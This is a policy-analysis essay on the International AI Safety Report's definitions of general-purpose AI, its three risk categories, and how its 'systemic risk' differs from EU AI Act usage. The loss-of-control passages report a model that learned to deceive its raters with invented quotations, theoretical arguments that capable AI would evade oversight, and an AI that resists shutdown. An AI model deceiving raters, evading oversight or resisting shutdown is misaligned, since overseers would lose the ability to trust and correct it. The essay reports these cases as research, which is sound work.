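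"Foundation model" was a third candidate. The term came from a 2021 Stanford paper whose first author, Rishi Bommasani, was in the writing group for both the Interim Report and the 2025 Report. It was more precise than "general-purpose AI" and less loaded than "frontier AI", but it describes a model as something for others to build on, and the writers wanted to cover finished products such as ChatGPT as well as the models inside them. They kept it for the glossary, where the 2025 entry defines a foundation model as one kind of general-purpose AI model.

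### The report's definition

The short definition of general-purpose AI, which both editions repeat throughout, is "AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks". The full definition depends on the distinction between a model and a system. The model is the mathematical core, and a system combines one or more models with other parts, such as an interface, to make something useful. GPT-4 is a model, and the ChatGPT app that runs on it is a system.

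The 2025 Report counts a model as general-purpose if it can do many different kinds of task or can be adapted to do so. Adapting a model can mean fine-tuning it (training it further on a much smaller dataset), prompting it in particular ways, or building it into a larger system. A system is general-purpose if it is built on a general-purpose model.

A general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose AI after someone specialises it. If a hospital fine-tuned a large language model to write discharge letters and nothing else, the result would still count, but a program the hospital trained from scratch for the same job would not. The Interim Report likewise counts systems that use a specialised model derived from a general-purpose one.

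A model that works only with text qualifies as general-purpose if it can do enough different things with text. The report also counts AI that performs a wide range of "sufficiently distinct tasks" within a single field such as structural biology.

The Interim Report distinguishes general-purpose AI from both narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking search results or playing chess. AGI is a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The report calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept" than AGI, and many existing systems already fit it.

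Within this large class, both editions focus on AI that is "at least as capable as today's most advanced general-purpose AI". A less capable system can therefore meet the definition and still fall outside the focus.

The glossary of the 2025 Report is not quite consistent with its introduction. The glossary defines general-purpose AI by what systems are designed for, namely "to perform a wide range of tasks across various domains", while the introduction defines it by what a model can do. The introduction also includes models that work in only one domain, such as AlphaFold-3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules and so hardly fits the glossary's definition.

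### The reasons the writers gave

The Interim Report gave three reasons for its scope: there was little time, general-purpose AI had made the fastest progress, and researchers had studied its risks less. The 2025 Report repeated only the last two.

All three are reasons for leaving out narrow AI, but not for preferring "general-purpose" to "frontier", because frontier AI had advanced just as fast and its risks were no better understood. The International AI Safety Report does not reject or criticise the word "frontier" in either edition. The writers define it neutrally in the glossary, which would have been a natural place to say so if they had thought it slanted.

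Bengio came closest to discussing the choice in a closing note to the Interim Report. He wrote that restricting the scope to general-purpose AI was "the right decision", but that AI is so varied that any subgroup is hard to define cleanly. He promised a more detailed account of what the scope included and excluded. Apparently as a result, the 2025 Report explains what adapting a model means and gives a clearer rule about specialised models.

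We can only infer the motive. Bengio may have wanted to avoid "frontier" because the word was contested, and with Narayanan, Nelson and Schaake among his advisers he would have heard the case against it. But there are more practical explanations. "General-purpose AI" was already in the Bletchley definition. The EU, which was about to have a law on general-purpose AI, had nominees on the panel, as did several of its member states. The writers also needed to cite research on models that were no longer the best. Any of these would explain the change even if nobody was trying to avoid a dispute over the word, and all of them may have contributed.

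### Did the new word change the subject?

The choice of term made little difference to the report's main subject. The Bletchley Declaration describes frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", and the report focuses on general-purpose AI at least as capable as today's most advanced. These are nearly the same set of systems. In most of the passages about new capabilities, "frontier AI" could replace "general-purpose AI" without loss of meaning.

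The definitions differ on borderline systems. The entries below apply each definition as written to particular systems, treating the EU's draft and final versions together because they produce the same results here.

| System | Bletchley, 2023 | Interim Report, 2024 | 2025 Report | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A leading chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An older open-weight model | No, because it is behind the frontier | Yes, but outside the main focus | Yes, but outside the main focus | Yes |
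| AlphaFold 3 | Probably not, unless it counts as narrow AI that could cause harm | Yes, as a named example | Yes, as a named example | Doubtful |
| A classifier trained only to rank job applicants | No | No, though evidence about such systems counts | No, though evidence about such systems counts | No, but its use makes it high-risk |
| An autonomous weapon | Unclear | No, explicitly out of scope | No, explicitly out of scope | No |

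The clearest gain from the change is that older models stay in scope. Under the report's definition, a language model from 2022 is still general-purpose AI, and it will be in 2030. Bletchley's organisers had put "sub-frontier foundation models" outside the summit's scope, in a diagram in the UK government's discussion paper. But people go on using old models for years, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once the public can download it.

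AlphaFold 3 is harder to classify, partly because the Bletchley summit had two definitions of frontier AI. The discussion paper excluded "powerful narrow AI systems" and gave an earlier version of AlphaFold as an example. In the Declaration, published a few days later, the countries included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". The diagram of the summit's scope likewise has a box for narrow AI with dangerous capabilities, such as models for bioengineering. The report has no such category, so narrow systems are out of scope even if they are dangerous. On paper, the move to "general-purpose AI" therefore excluded systems that the catastrophic-risk camp cares about a good deal.

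In practice the writers brought much of this back into scope by counting breadth within a single field. The most powerful biological models counted as general-purpose because they can predict and design many kinds of molecule. Similarly, British officials had called DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator, narrow in October 2023, but the Interim Report listed it as a general-purpose model the following May. An explainer from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, had already counted it among the most advanced foundation models. The classification depended on who was counting tasks, and nobody had said how to count them, such as whether drawing a dog and drawing a wiring diagram are different tasks.

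This loose wording helped both camps. It let the report cover biological models, for people worried about engineered pandemics, as well as image generators, which are already harming people through faked sexual images and political deepfakes.

The change to "general-purpose AI" did less for people subject to automated decisions. The systems in the civil-society letter's examples of present harm, which fire workers or profile loan applicants, are usually narrow, so they fall outside the report's scope, as they had fallen outside Bletchley's. The summit's diagram divided narrow AI into dangerous and "low risk" systems, and a hiring classifier fit neither category well. Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, by contrast, called screening job applicants a "patently 'high risk'" task.

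They had also used "general-purpose AI" for a much larger class of systems than Bengio's team did. Their usage would include a versatile statistical model that an agency could adapt to allocate benefits, which the report's definition would probably exclude unless the model could also do a wide variety of other things. A reader from the present-harm camp might therefore have welcomed the term and only later found that it covered less than expected.

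The rule about specialised models narrows this exclusion. If a company builds its hiring tool by fine-tuning a large language model, the tool counts as general-purpose AI and the report covers it. A classifier trained only on the company's own records would count as narrow, even though a rejected applicant would notice no difference. As more companies build on large language models, the same definition covers more of the systems that worry the present-harm camp.

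The report mentions autonomous weapons as a military use of narrow AI and leaves them out because "such topics are covered in other fora". The definition alone does not explain this exclusion, since a weapon could run on a general-purpose model and would then meet the definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* also leaves out military settings, while acknowledging that they are an important part of the subject.

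### The evidence about narrow AI

Both editions exclude narrow AI, but they add that it can pose significant risks and that they use evidence about it "across the report". They name biased hiring decisions, car crashes and harmful medical recommendations as harms it can cause.

The writers could hardly have discussed bias without drawing on research into other kinds of AI. By 2024, researchers had spent many years studying discrimination by face-analysis software, credit scoring and medical algorithms, but had done much less work on large language models. The Interim Report's summary says that bias "in AI systems generally" is well evidenced and remains unsolved for general-purpose AI too. The 2025 Report's section on human oversight similarly relies on research into automated decision-making, which found that people who supervise such systems tend to trust them too much.

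How much this evidence proves depends on whether both kinds of system share the cause of the problem. A classifier trained on biased records and a chatbot trained on biased text have a similar flaw, so it is reasonable to expect bias in both. But an error rate measured on a hiring classifier does not predict how often a chatbot will make the same mistake, because the chatbot has different training data and people can ask it for almost anything.

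Writers concerned with catastrophe also borrow examples from narrow AI. Anderljung and colleagues excluded narrow models from their definition of frontier AI, yet their first example of how AI could help to create chemical weapons was a narrow drug-discovery system. Researchers had told it to look for highly toxic molecules, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The experiment showed what a specialised tool could do for people who already understood chemistry, but left open whether a chatbot could do as much for somebody who did not.

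## How do the three categories of risk put present and future harms together?

The 2025 Report, the *International AI Safety Report*, groups risks under three headings: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The Interim Report, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, used the same three. Neither edition has a heading for present harms, future harms or catastrophes, the divisions people had quarrelled over in 2023.

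The International AI Safety Report never states a rule for deciding where a risk belongs, but the glossary of the 2025 edition implies one. Malicious use means "employing AI to intentionally cause harm". Malfunctioning is a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. Systemic risks are broader risks to society from developing and deploying general-purpose AI, beyond what any single model can do (EU law uses the term in another sense). By these definitions, a harm that somebody intended is malicious use, and an unintended harm is a malfunction if a system failed. The remaining harms are systemic and come from many people and organisations using AI at once.

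If a fraudster clones a doctor's voice to get money out of a patient, that is malicious use. If a hospital's chatbot invents a dosage, that is a malfunction. The categories overlap slightly. For example, if most of a country's hospitals rely on the same model and a bug stops them all on the same morning, the International AI Safety Report counts the risk as systemic, although a malfunction set it off.

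The 2025 Report states in its executive summary that every category contains risks that have already materialised and risks that might do so in the next few years. The categories don't sort risks by date or size, or by any of the other distinctions that Prunkl and Whittlestone had found mixed together in "near-term" and "long-term". The Interim Report had said something similar in its summary, but only about malicious use, which ranged from well-evidenced scams to uses that some experts expected in the coming years.

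The old division between present and future harms survived in one place, the two pages of key findings that open the 2025 Report. They separate harms that are "already well established" from risks for which evidence "is gradually emerging". The first group includes scams, faked sexual images, unreliable answers, biased outputs and privacy violations. The second includes large-scale effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control. Both groups draw on all three categories, so the claim in the executive summary holds up. But a minister who reads only the key findings still gets something close to the old division, based on strength of evidence rather than timing.

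### The 13 risks

The table lists the risks in the order of the 2025 Report, with the evidence as the Report describes it. The last column shows the May 2024 heading where the 2025 Report changed it in substance.

| Category | Risk | Evidence, as described in January 2025 | Earlier heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Incident reports are common, but reliable statistics are lacking | |
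| Malicious use | Manipulation of public opinion | Limited evidence on how common or effective it is | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | AI can do tasks of low and medium complexity; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more | |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical attacks | Some ability to give instructions for known weapons; real attempts still need substantial resources and expertise | Dual use science risks |
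| Malfunctions | Reliability issues | Known cases of harm, but limited evidence on how widespread they are | Product functionality issues |
| Malfunctions | Bias | Several well-documented cases, with new and subtler forms since May 2024 | Bias and underrepresentation |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Hypothetical; broad consensus that current AI lacks the capabilities | |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Adoption is rapid; many people could lose their jobs, though new jobs may offset the losses | |
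| Systemic risks | Global AI R&D divide | Already present: research is concentrated in a few Western countries and China | Global AI divide |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration and single points of failure | A few companies already dominate; simultaneous failures are possible | |
| Systemic risks | Environmental risks | Use of energy, water and raw materials has risen rapidly | |
| Systemic risks | Privacy risks | Leaks can happen, but researchers have found no widespread violations | |
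| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | The law is unsettled and lawsuits are under way | |

All 13 risks were already in the Interim Report, in the same order. The most telling change of name is from "dual use science" to "biological and chemical attacks". The new name clearly belongs under malicious use, because an attack is a harm, while dual-use science is research that can serve good or bad ends. The new name is also more alarming, and the evidence had become more worrying too. In May 2024 the Interim Report found no strong evidence that current systems posed this risk, but by January 2025 one AI company had raised its own assessment of biological risk from "low" to "medium".

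The change from "AI divide" to "AI R&D divide" narrowed the subject to who does the research and development. In his closing note to the Interim Report, Bengio had wanted more on the divide that keeps people around the world from enjoying AI's benefits equally. The heading on bias no longer includes "underrepresentation", but the word still appears in a cross-reference at the end of the section, and the section still discusses at length which groups are missing from training data.

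The 2025 Report contradicts itself on privacy, or comes close to it. It lists privacy violations among the well-established harms in its key findings, but reports no evidence of widespread violations in the executive summary a few pages later. The key findings may refer to experiments that extracted personal data from models, or to the common practice of training on such data without consent, but the Report doesn't explain.

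### Bias beside loss of control

"Malfunctions" is the shortest category and the most surprising. It has a section on unreliable answers, then eight pages on bias and ten on loss of control. The last two sections follow the same template, with key points, definitions, what is new since the Interim Report, gaps in the evidence and difficulties for policymakers. Scenarios that might end in the "marginalisation or extinction of humanity" come right after a discussion of image generators that draw older people in a limited range of roles.

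One technical reason for putting present and future harms together is that both can arise when people train a system to do something they didn't intend. Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. According to the 2025 Report's section on bias, this can build the raters' own slant into the model. The section on loss of control describes an experiment with the same kind of training, in which raters had little time to judge summaries of a text. The system learned to write summaries that were more convincing but less accurate, some with invented quotations that the raters took for real.

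The UK government's discussion paper of October 2023 makes this link explicitly, describing discrimination by a biased model as "a kind of alignment problem" (alignment is the task of getting AI to act as people intend). Brauner and Chan had made the same link from the catastrophic-risk side with their health algorithm example. The 2025 Report mostly relies on the heading to make the link, but its executive summary mentions that explaining a model's decisions could help with malfunctions "ranging from bias and factual inaccuracy to loss of control".

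The resemblance is limited, because a model can be biased without planning anything. For the kind of loss of control the section mostly discusses, a system would need much greater capabilities than today's, including the ability to act autonomously and evade oversight, and would have to use them against the people in charge.

The evidence differs accordingly. Researchers measure bias in products that people already use, but for loss of control they have to rely on tests for early signs of the necessary capabilities, small experiments and mathematical models. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the AI still went to the old place. The mathematical models suggest that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would tend to evade control, because an overseer might interfere with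 almost any goal. The International AI Safety Report cautions that some of these models assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which is false. Putting bias and loss of control under the same heading therefore doesn't make the well-documented cases of bias evidence for forecasts about loss of control.

The present-harm camp gains a good deal from the arrangement. Discrimination is a risk of advanced AI in its own right, with its own evidence and nearly as much space as loss of control, and nobody has to show that it leads to something bigger. But the camp loses a way of talking about the cause. "Malfunction" suggests a fault in a machine that an engineer might fix, whereas Gebru, Bender and colleagues had insisted that accountability lies with the builders. The section itself is better than its heading. It traces bias to racism and sexism in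 historical data and to developers' design choices, and it recommends including the groups affected. A reader who skims the contents page, though, will see a technical defect. None of the 13 headings is about the workers who label and filter training data, although the glossary has an entry for their "ghost work".

The International AI Safety Report classes loss of control as a malfunction, an ordinary engineering word, alongside problems that nobody disputes. This gets the catastrophic-risk camp's concern into a scientific synthesis and probably makes it harder to dismiss as science fiction. But the risk also loses the special rank that signatories of the extinction statement had claimed for it. The report cites that statement late in a subsection, as one piece of evidence of expert concern, and adds that losing control need not be catastrophic, since computer viruses have long spread almost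 irreversibly without bringing down the internet.

### A definition of safety that includes discrimination

Bias belongs in a report on AI safety only if "safety" is defined broadly enough to include it. Bristow and colleagues had already objected to reserving the word for the risk of human extinction.

The Interim Report's glossary defines safety broadly enough to cover almost any harm from AI. It defines safety and security together as "the protection, wellbeing, and autonomy of civil society and the population", and explains that the report often uses "safety" to mean preventing AI-related harms or protecting people against them. A hiring tool that rejects a woman because of her sex causes an AI-related harm, so preventing that is safety work, as is preventing an AI-enabled pandemic.

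The 2025 Report's glossary defines safety more narrowly, as an AI system's property of "avoiding harmful outputs", such as dangerous information given to users or costly malfunctions in high-stakes settings. Discrimination still counts as a safety problem under this definition, because a biased decision about a loan or a patient is a harmful output. Most of the systemic risks fit less easily. A model could put translators out of work or add to a data centre's demand for water without ever producing a harmful output. The definition therefore suits malicious use and malfunctions, but systemic risks, the largest category with six of the 13 risks, depend on the older and broader sense of the word.

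### Where the grouping came from

People had sorted the dangers of AI in similar ways before. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) comes closest, adding "structure" to the familiar pair of accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that both familiar categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of events. They gave the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad next to competitors' cars. Structural risk covers such pressures on the people who build AI, and also how AI changes the situation around it. For example, AI could make a country's nuclear missiles easier to find, which would make a first strike more tempting.

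Misuse and accidents correspond fairly well to malicious use and malfunctions, but "structure" does not correspond to "systemic risks", which are mostly consequences for society, such as lost jobs or pollution. The Interim Report treats competition between developers, the kind of pressure that interested Zwetsloot and Dafoe, as a "cross-cutting risk factor", something that makes several risks worse. The 2025 Report moves it to the chapter on managing risk. Neither report therefore counts a race between companies as a risk in itself.

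There is firmer evidence that the Interim Report drew on the UK government's discussion paper. Besides the opening sentence, the two share the heading "dual use science risks" and, almost word for word, "cross-cutting risk factors". But the discussion paper had different main headings: societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It put bias under societal harms, along with disruption to the labour market and a degraded information environment, and treated loss of control separately.

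Bengio's team moved bias out of the societal harms, removed the separate heading for loss of control and put the two together. In effect, they turned the officials' passing remark about bias and alignment into part of the report's structure. The British headings had lined up fairly closely with the camps, so this change is the most suggestive evidence that someone wanted to stop the categories from doing so. It isn't proof, because a team that simply wanted to sort risks by cause, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe had done, would have made the same move.

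*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also sorts by cause. Its four sources of catastrophe are malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks (accidents made more likely by a poor safety culture) and rogue AIs that escape control. The phrase "malicious use" matches the Report's wording here too. Mantas Mazeika was in the writing group for both editions, the Interim Report thanks Dan Hendrycks, and the 2025 Report cites the paper several times on loss of control. These links don't show that the three categories came from the paper, and the differences are large. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to explain how disasters happen, so they gave headings to races and careless organisations but not to ordinary discrimination.

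The International AI Safety Report cites a source for only one part of the scheme, the definition of systemic risks. That definition comes from a 2024 research grant announcement by the UK's AI Safety Institute, which also housed the report's secretariat.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri, Grundy and colleagues, 2024), a database based at MIT, was a later attempt to compare all such schemes. It collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and sorted them twice, by cause and by subject. The sorting by cause separately records whether a human or an AI brought about the harm, whether the harm was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment. The sorting by subject has seven domains. The next table applies each scheme to the same five problems.

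| Problem | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | UK discussion paper | Hendrycks and colleagues | Bengio's team | MIT repository, by subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination by a model | Accident | Societal harm | No heading | Malfunction | Discrimination and toxicity |
| A terrorist's bioweapon | Misuse | Misuse | Malicious use | Malicious use | Malicious actors |
| An AI that resists shutdown | Accident | Loss of control | Rogue AIs | Malfunction | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
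| Mass unemployment | Structure | Societal harm | AI race | Systemic risk | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |
| Companies cutting corners to win | Structure | Cross-cutting factor | AI race | Risk factor or management problem | Socioeconomic and environmental harms |

Among the groupings of 2023 and after, only Bengio's puts the biased model and the AI that resists shutdown in the same category. The MIT repository separates them by subject, though its classification by cause could still describe both as unintended harms caused by an AI after deployment. Because Slattery and colleagues used two classifications, they didn't have to choose between subject and cause, as Bengio's team did. But a table of contents can have only one order, and a policymaker can remember three categories more easily than a grid.

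### Hard cases

It is not obvious that bias is a malfunction when the model describes society accurately. Image generators tend to draw pilots as men, and most pilots are men. The 2025 Report answers this partly by saying that the generators exaggerate such patterns, which anyone would count as an error. But it acknowledges that a harmful stereotype can be hard to distinguish from accurate knowledge of the world. A doctor, for example, may need to know that a disease is more common in one population than in another.

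Even when everyone agrees on the facts, a model's accuracy doesn't settle whether it is fair. Suppose a lender rejects applicants whom a model flags as likely to default. In group A, 50 out of 100 applicants would default, and in group B, 20 out of 100. In each group, the model catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags would default. In group A it flags 50 people, including 10 of the 50 who would have repaid. In group B it flags 20, including 4 of the 80 who would have repaid. A reliable applicant therefore has a 20% chance of being rejected in group A and a 5% chance in group B. As long as the groups default at different rates and the model makes mistakes, nobody can equalise all three of these measures across the groups. The 2025 Report mentions an "impossibility theorem" about fairness of this kind, and adds that some researchers think several criteria can be met to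 a significant extent in practice.

The best defence of the heading is that the glossary defines malfunction by what the developer or user intended, so a tool can match its data and still malfunction. If an employer wants to find the best applicants but the tool has learned to copy managers who used to pass over women, it fails at its task even if it predicts those managers' choices accurately. The same test explains a failure in the opposite direction, when Google's Gemini drew German soldiers of the Second World War with a range of ethnic backgrounds, apparently because of an attempt to make its pictures more diverse. The defence is weaker where the bias is deliberate. The report lists content filters that align a model with a particular worldview among the sources of bias, but such a filter may work exactly as its developer intended.

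Loss of control raises a similar doubt. An AI that learns to deceive its raters because deception earns high ratings has done what its training rewarded, so the failure may seem to be the developers' rather than the AI's. It still counts as a malfunction because the category again refers to intention, and the developers wanted true summaries, for which the ratings were only a stand-in. The report calls this "goal misspecification", a mismatch between the objective someone gives an AI and what that person had in mind.

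Other versions of loss of control fit worse. The 2025 Report distinguishes "active" scenarios, in which a system undermines human control, from "passive" ones, in which people hand over decisions to systems that they trust or that are too fast or complicated to supervise. In a passive scenario, every system might work as intended while competition pushes people to hand over more decisions, which sounds like a systemic risk. In some active scenarios, a person deliberately tells an AI to resist interference. That is closer to malicious use, although the person may believe that giving machines control of the world is right, and the report quotes a founding figure of machine learning who argued that "we should not resist succession". So loss of control belongs partly to all three categories.

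The definition of loss of control also changed. In the Interim Report, it meant that "society can no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems even when they are clearly causing harm, which would have suited the systemic category quite well. The 2025 definition is about systems that come to operate outside anyone's control. In defence of placing loss of control under malfunctions, the section concentrates on the active scenarios, and researchers have given most of their attention to those that nobody intends. "Malfunction" is a fair description of these, and splitting the subject over three chapters would have made it harder to follow.

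Among the risks the report calls systemic, privacy fits the category least well. The report divides it into risks from training, risks from use and risks from people who intend harm, and two of those could go in the other categories. A chatbot that recites somebody's medical record from its training data has malfunctioned. A stalker who uses AI to work out where a person lives is using it maliciously. Only the mass collection of personal data, mostly without people's knowledge, looks systemic. The best argument for keeping privacy under systemic risks may be that mass collection adds to the other two risks, since without it there would be much less data to leak. Slattery and colleagues avoid the problem by giving privacy and security their own domain.

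The scheme is worst at handling harm that somebody foresees, doesn't want and accepts. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks that Bengio's adviser Stuart Russell co-wrote, calls this type "willful indifference". It covers a company that knows its product is doing damage and carries on because the product makes money. The company isn't malicious in the glossary's sense, since harm isn't its aim, and the product may not be malfunctioning. If the damage is widespread, it can be classed as a systemic risk. This is arguably how copyright came to be included, since developers chose to train on other people's work. But a systemic risk is one caused by deployment, not by anyone in particular. The 2025 Report cites *TASRA* on passive loss of control but has no equivalent of willful indifference.

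One can defend the omission by arguing that a scientific synthesis with no mandate to recommend policy should avoid assigning blame, and that the report does mention commercial motives where they matter, such as the incentive to release products before testing them adequately. But what it omits was a large part of the present-harm camp's complaint. The employers and lenders in the civil-society letter to Sunak rarely mean to hurt anyone, and their systems often do what they were bought to do.

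## What does "systemic risk" mean in the report, and why does EU law mean something else?

Economists and bank regulators used the term "systemic risk" long before anyone applied it to AI. During the bank runs of the 1930s, a local bank's failure could frighten depositors elsewhere into withdrawing their money, which made sound banks fail too. According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025), one of the most cited definitions concerns "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". After the crash of 2008, the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz described systemic risk as a series of losses that spread along a chain of institutions or markets.

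In this sense, a loss can be enormous without being systemic. If a million people lose their savings in unrelated bad investments, the financial system still works. But the collapse of a single little-known fund is systemic if it drags down the banks that lent to it.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risks" to mean risks to society from the widespread deployment of AI, "beyond the capabilities of individual models". A risk can be systemic in this sense without involving a chain of failures.

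### The report's six systemic risks

Of the six, only single points of failure, which shares an entry with market concentration, clearly fits the financial sense. Finance, healthcare and cybersecurity increasingly rely on a few dominant models, so one flaw could expose many banks and government agencies to attack at once. Because these sectors depend on one another, the damage could spread further, and the 2025 Report acknowledges that there is no established method for predicting how far. The comparison with a bank run is still loose, because hospitals that share a faulty model fail together after buying the same product, much as banks may fail together because they hold the same bad asset.

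Copyright is the worst fit, because if a developer trains a model on a novel without permission, the novelist may lose income, but no other novelist's rights fail as a result. There are some harmful knock-on effects, but they don't amount to the breakdown of a system. According to the 2025 Report, rights holders have been restricting access to their data, and companies facing legal uncertainty disclose less about what they train on, which makes outside safety research harder.

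The entries on jobs, privacy and the global divide in AI research don't fit much better. Laid-off workers might spend less until other businesses failed too, but the section on labour is mainly about wages, displacement and inequality. A privacy breach, such as a leaked medical record, doesn't cause further breaches. The research divide is a lasting inequality rather than a sudden collapse.

Environmental harm is a borderline case of systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues count it as systemic because climate change has tipping points and a hotter planet uses more energy for cooling. But the estimates in the 2025 Report implied that AI caused between 0.1% and 0.28% of the world's energy-related greenhouse gas emissions, so its contribution to these effects was small at the time.

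### What the AI Act means by it

Under Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, a systemic risk is one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the models.

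"High-impact capabilities" are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This is almost the same as the Bletchley definition of frontier AI, so EU law in effect ties systemic risk to frontier models.

Regulators can't easily measure a model's capabilities, so the EU AI Act uses the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Under Article 51, they presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Ten thousand chips, each performing a thousand trillion of these per second, would need about 12 days to reach that threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and it can change the threshold.

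Companies whose models pose systemic risk as EU law defines it must assess and mitigate that risk. EUbusiness reported that these duties would apply to new models from 2 August 2025 and that the Commission could enforce them a year later. The International AI Safety Report's use of the term creates no legal duties.

The word "specific" in the Act's definition leads to some odd results. Hacker and colleagues think the prevailing reading is that a risk counts only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in older ones. Their clearest example is hallucination, where a model makes up facts. In one study they cite, GPT-3.5 hallucinated 40% of the time and the more advanced GPT-4 29%. Since hallucination becomes less frequent as models improve, it is hard to call it specific to the most advanced ones, although people may be more likely to believe false answers from a more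 convincing model.

The two definitions probably differ because they serve different purposes. EU legislators were writing rules for companies. A company can test and change its own model but can't prevent mass unemployment, so the legislators needed a definition limited to risks they could attribute to particular models. Hacker and colleagues object that the Act conflates the question of what a systemic risk is with the question of which models deserve extra rules. The International AI Safety Report sets no rules, and its writers needed a heading for harms that no single developer causes.

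EU legislators used the term before the report did. Kutterer (2024), in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, describes the political agreement of December 2023 as a move from "high" to "systemic" risk, and the Interim Report came out five months later. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses the term in a third sense. There it covers illegal content and harm to elections, fundamental rights and children on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. This sense is closer than the AI Act's to the one in Bengio's report, because a platform doesn't have to be technically advanced to count.

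### Four risks under the other headings

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply with the Act. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* names four "specified systemic risks" that every company following it must consider. The 2025 Report also covers all four, but lists none of them under systemic risks.

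| Risk | 2025 Report | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Malicious use (biological and chemical attacks only) | Specified systemic risk |
| Cyber offence | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Harmful manipulation | Malicious use | Specified systemic risk |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Specified systemic risk |
| Bias | Malfunction | Example to consider, as a risk to non-discrimination |
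| Single points of failure | Systemic risk | Example to consider, as a risk to critical sectors |
| Market concentration | Systemic risk | Nearest example to consider is concentration of power |
| Environment | Systemic risk | Example to consider |
| Privacy | Systemic risk | Example to consider |
| Jobs | Systemic risk | Nearest example to consider is economic security |
| Global AI research divide | Systemic risk | Not named |
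| Copyright | Systemic risk | Not named here, since separate duties apply |

The report uses "systemic" for risks that go beyond the capabilities of individual models, while the AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to those capabilities. For example, the report treats copyright infringement as a systemic risk, but EU law gives providers of general-purpose models copyright duties whether or not their models pose systemic risk.

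The reversal isn't complete, because companies that follow the Code must draw on the examples when they list a model's systemic risks. Harm to privacy or the environment could therefore still qualify. Such harm would have to be specific to high-impact capabilities, though, which is hard to show for privacy because older models leak personal data too. Hacker and colleagues think environmental harm meets this requirement, since the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy.

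The Act also suggests a broader list of systemic risks than the Code's four. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) quotes the examples in the Act's Recital 110, an explanatory passage, which include major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". Some of these would satisfy the present-harm camp. Hacker and colleagues describe considerable tension during the Code's drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or give equal attention to fundamental rights. They call the outcome a compromise, but say the risks it specifies are mostly traditional AI safety concerns.

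### A model that helps to make a pathogen

Suppose a company trains a model using 3 × 10^25 operations and finds that the model can guide someone with no laboratory experience through producing a dangerous pathogen.

The report categorises a harm by what people intend. If a terrorist uses a model to start an epidemic, that is malicious use. If an amateur who means no harm follows the model's bad advice about containment and infects the neighbours, that is a malfunction. Neither is a systemic risk, even if the outbreak closes schools and overwhelms hospitals around the world.

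The model is over the threshold in EU law, so regulators presume it has high-impact capabilities and the company must notify the AI Office, the Commission's body for such models. If the company follows the Code, it has to evaluate this risk before putting the model on the market. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it has to add safeguards and assess the model again. The category is the same whether or not the user intends harm, because the Code covers both attacks and accidents.

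An older model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations might offer the same help. The report's category would be the same, but the EU's presumption would not apply, so the model would carry the extra duties only if the Commission designated it.

The 2025 Report includes jobs and copyright under "systemic risks" but not pathogens, whereas biological weapons are among the first risks on the Code's list. A member of the European Parliament who relied on the Report's usage could wrongly conclude that the Act's duties on systemic risk don't cover biological weapons, or that they protect translators from losing their work.

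Legislators outside Europe could make a worse mistake by combining the report's list of risks with the Act's threshold. Their law might then require only the developers of the largest models to respect copyright, even though smaller models can also reproduce a novel.

The 2025 Report warns about the difference twice. In a note at the start of the chapter on systemic risks, it says that its meaning is "not identical" with the AI Act's, and in the glossary it quotes part of the Act's definition. The note is slightly misleading, because it describes the EU term as referring to a kind of model, when the Act defines it as a kind of risk. Neither warning mentions that biological attacks and loss of control can be systemic risks in the EU. The executive summary, which busy legislators are more likely to read, has no warning in its paragraph on systemic risks.

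### People who worked on both texts

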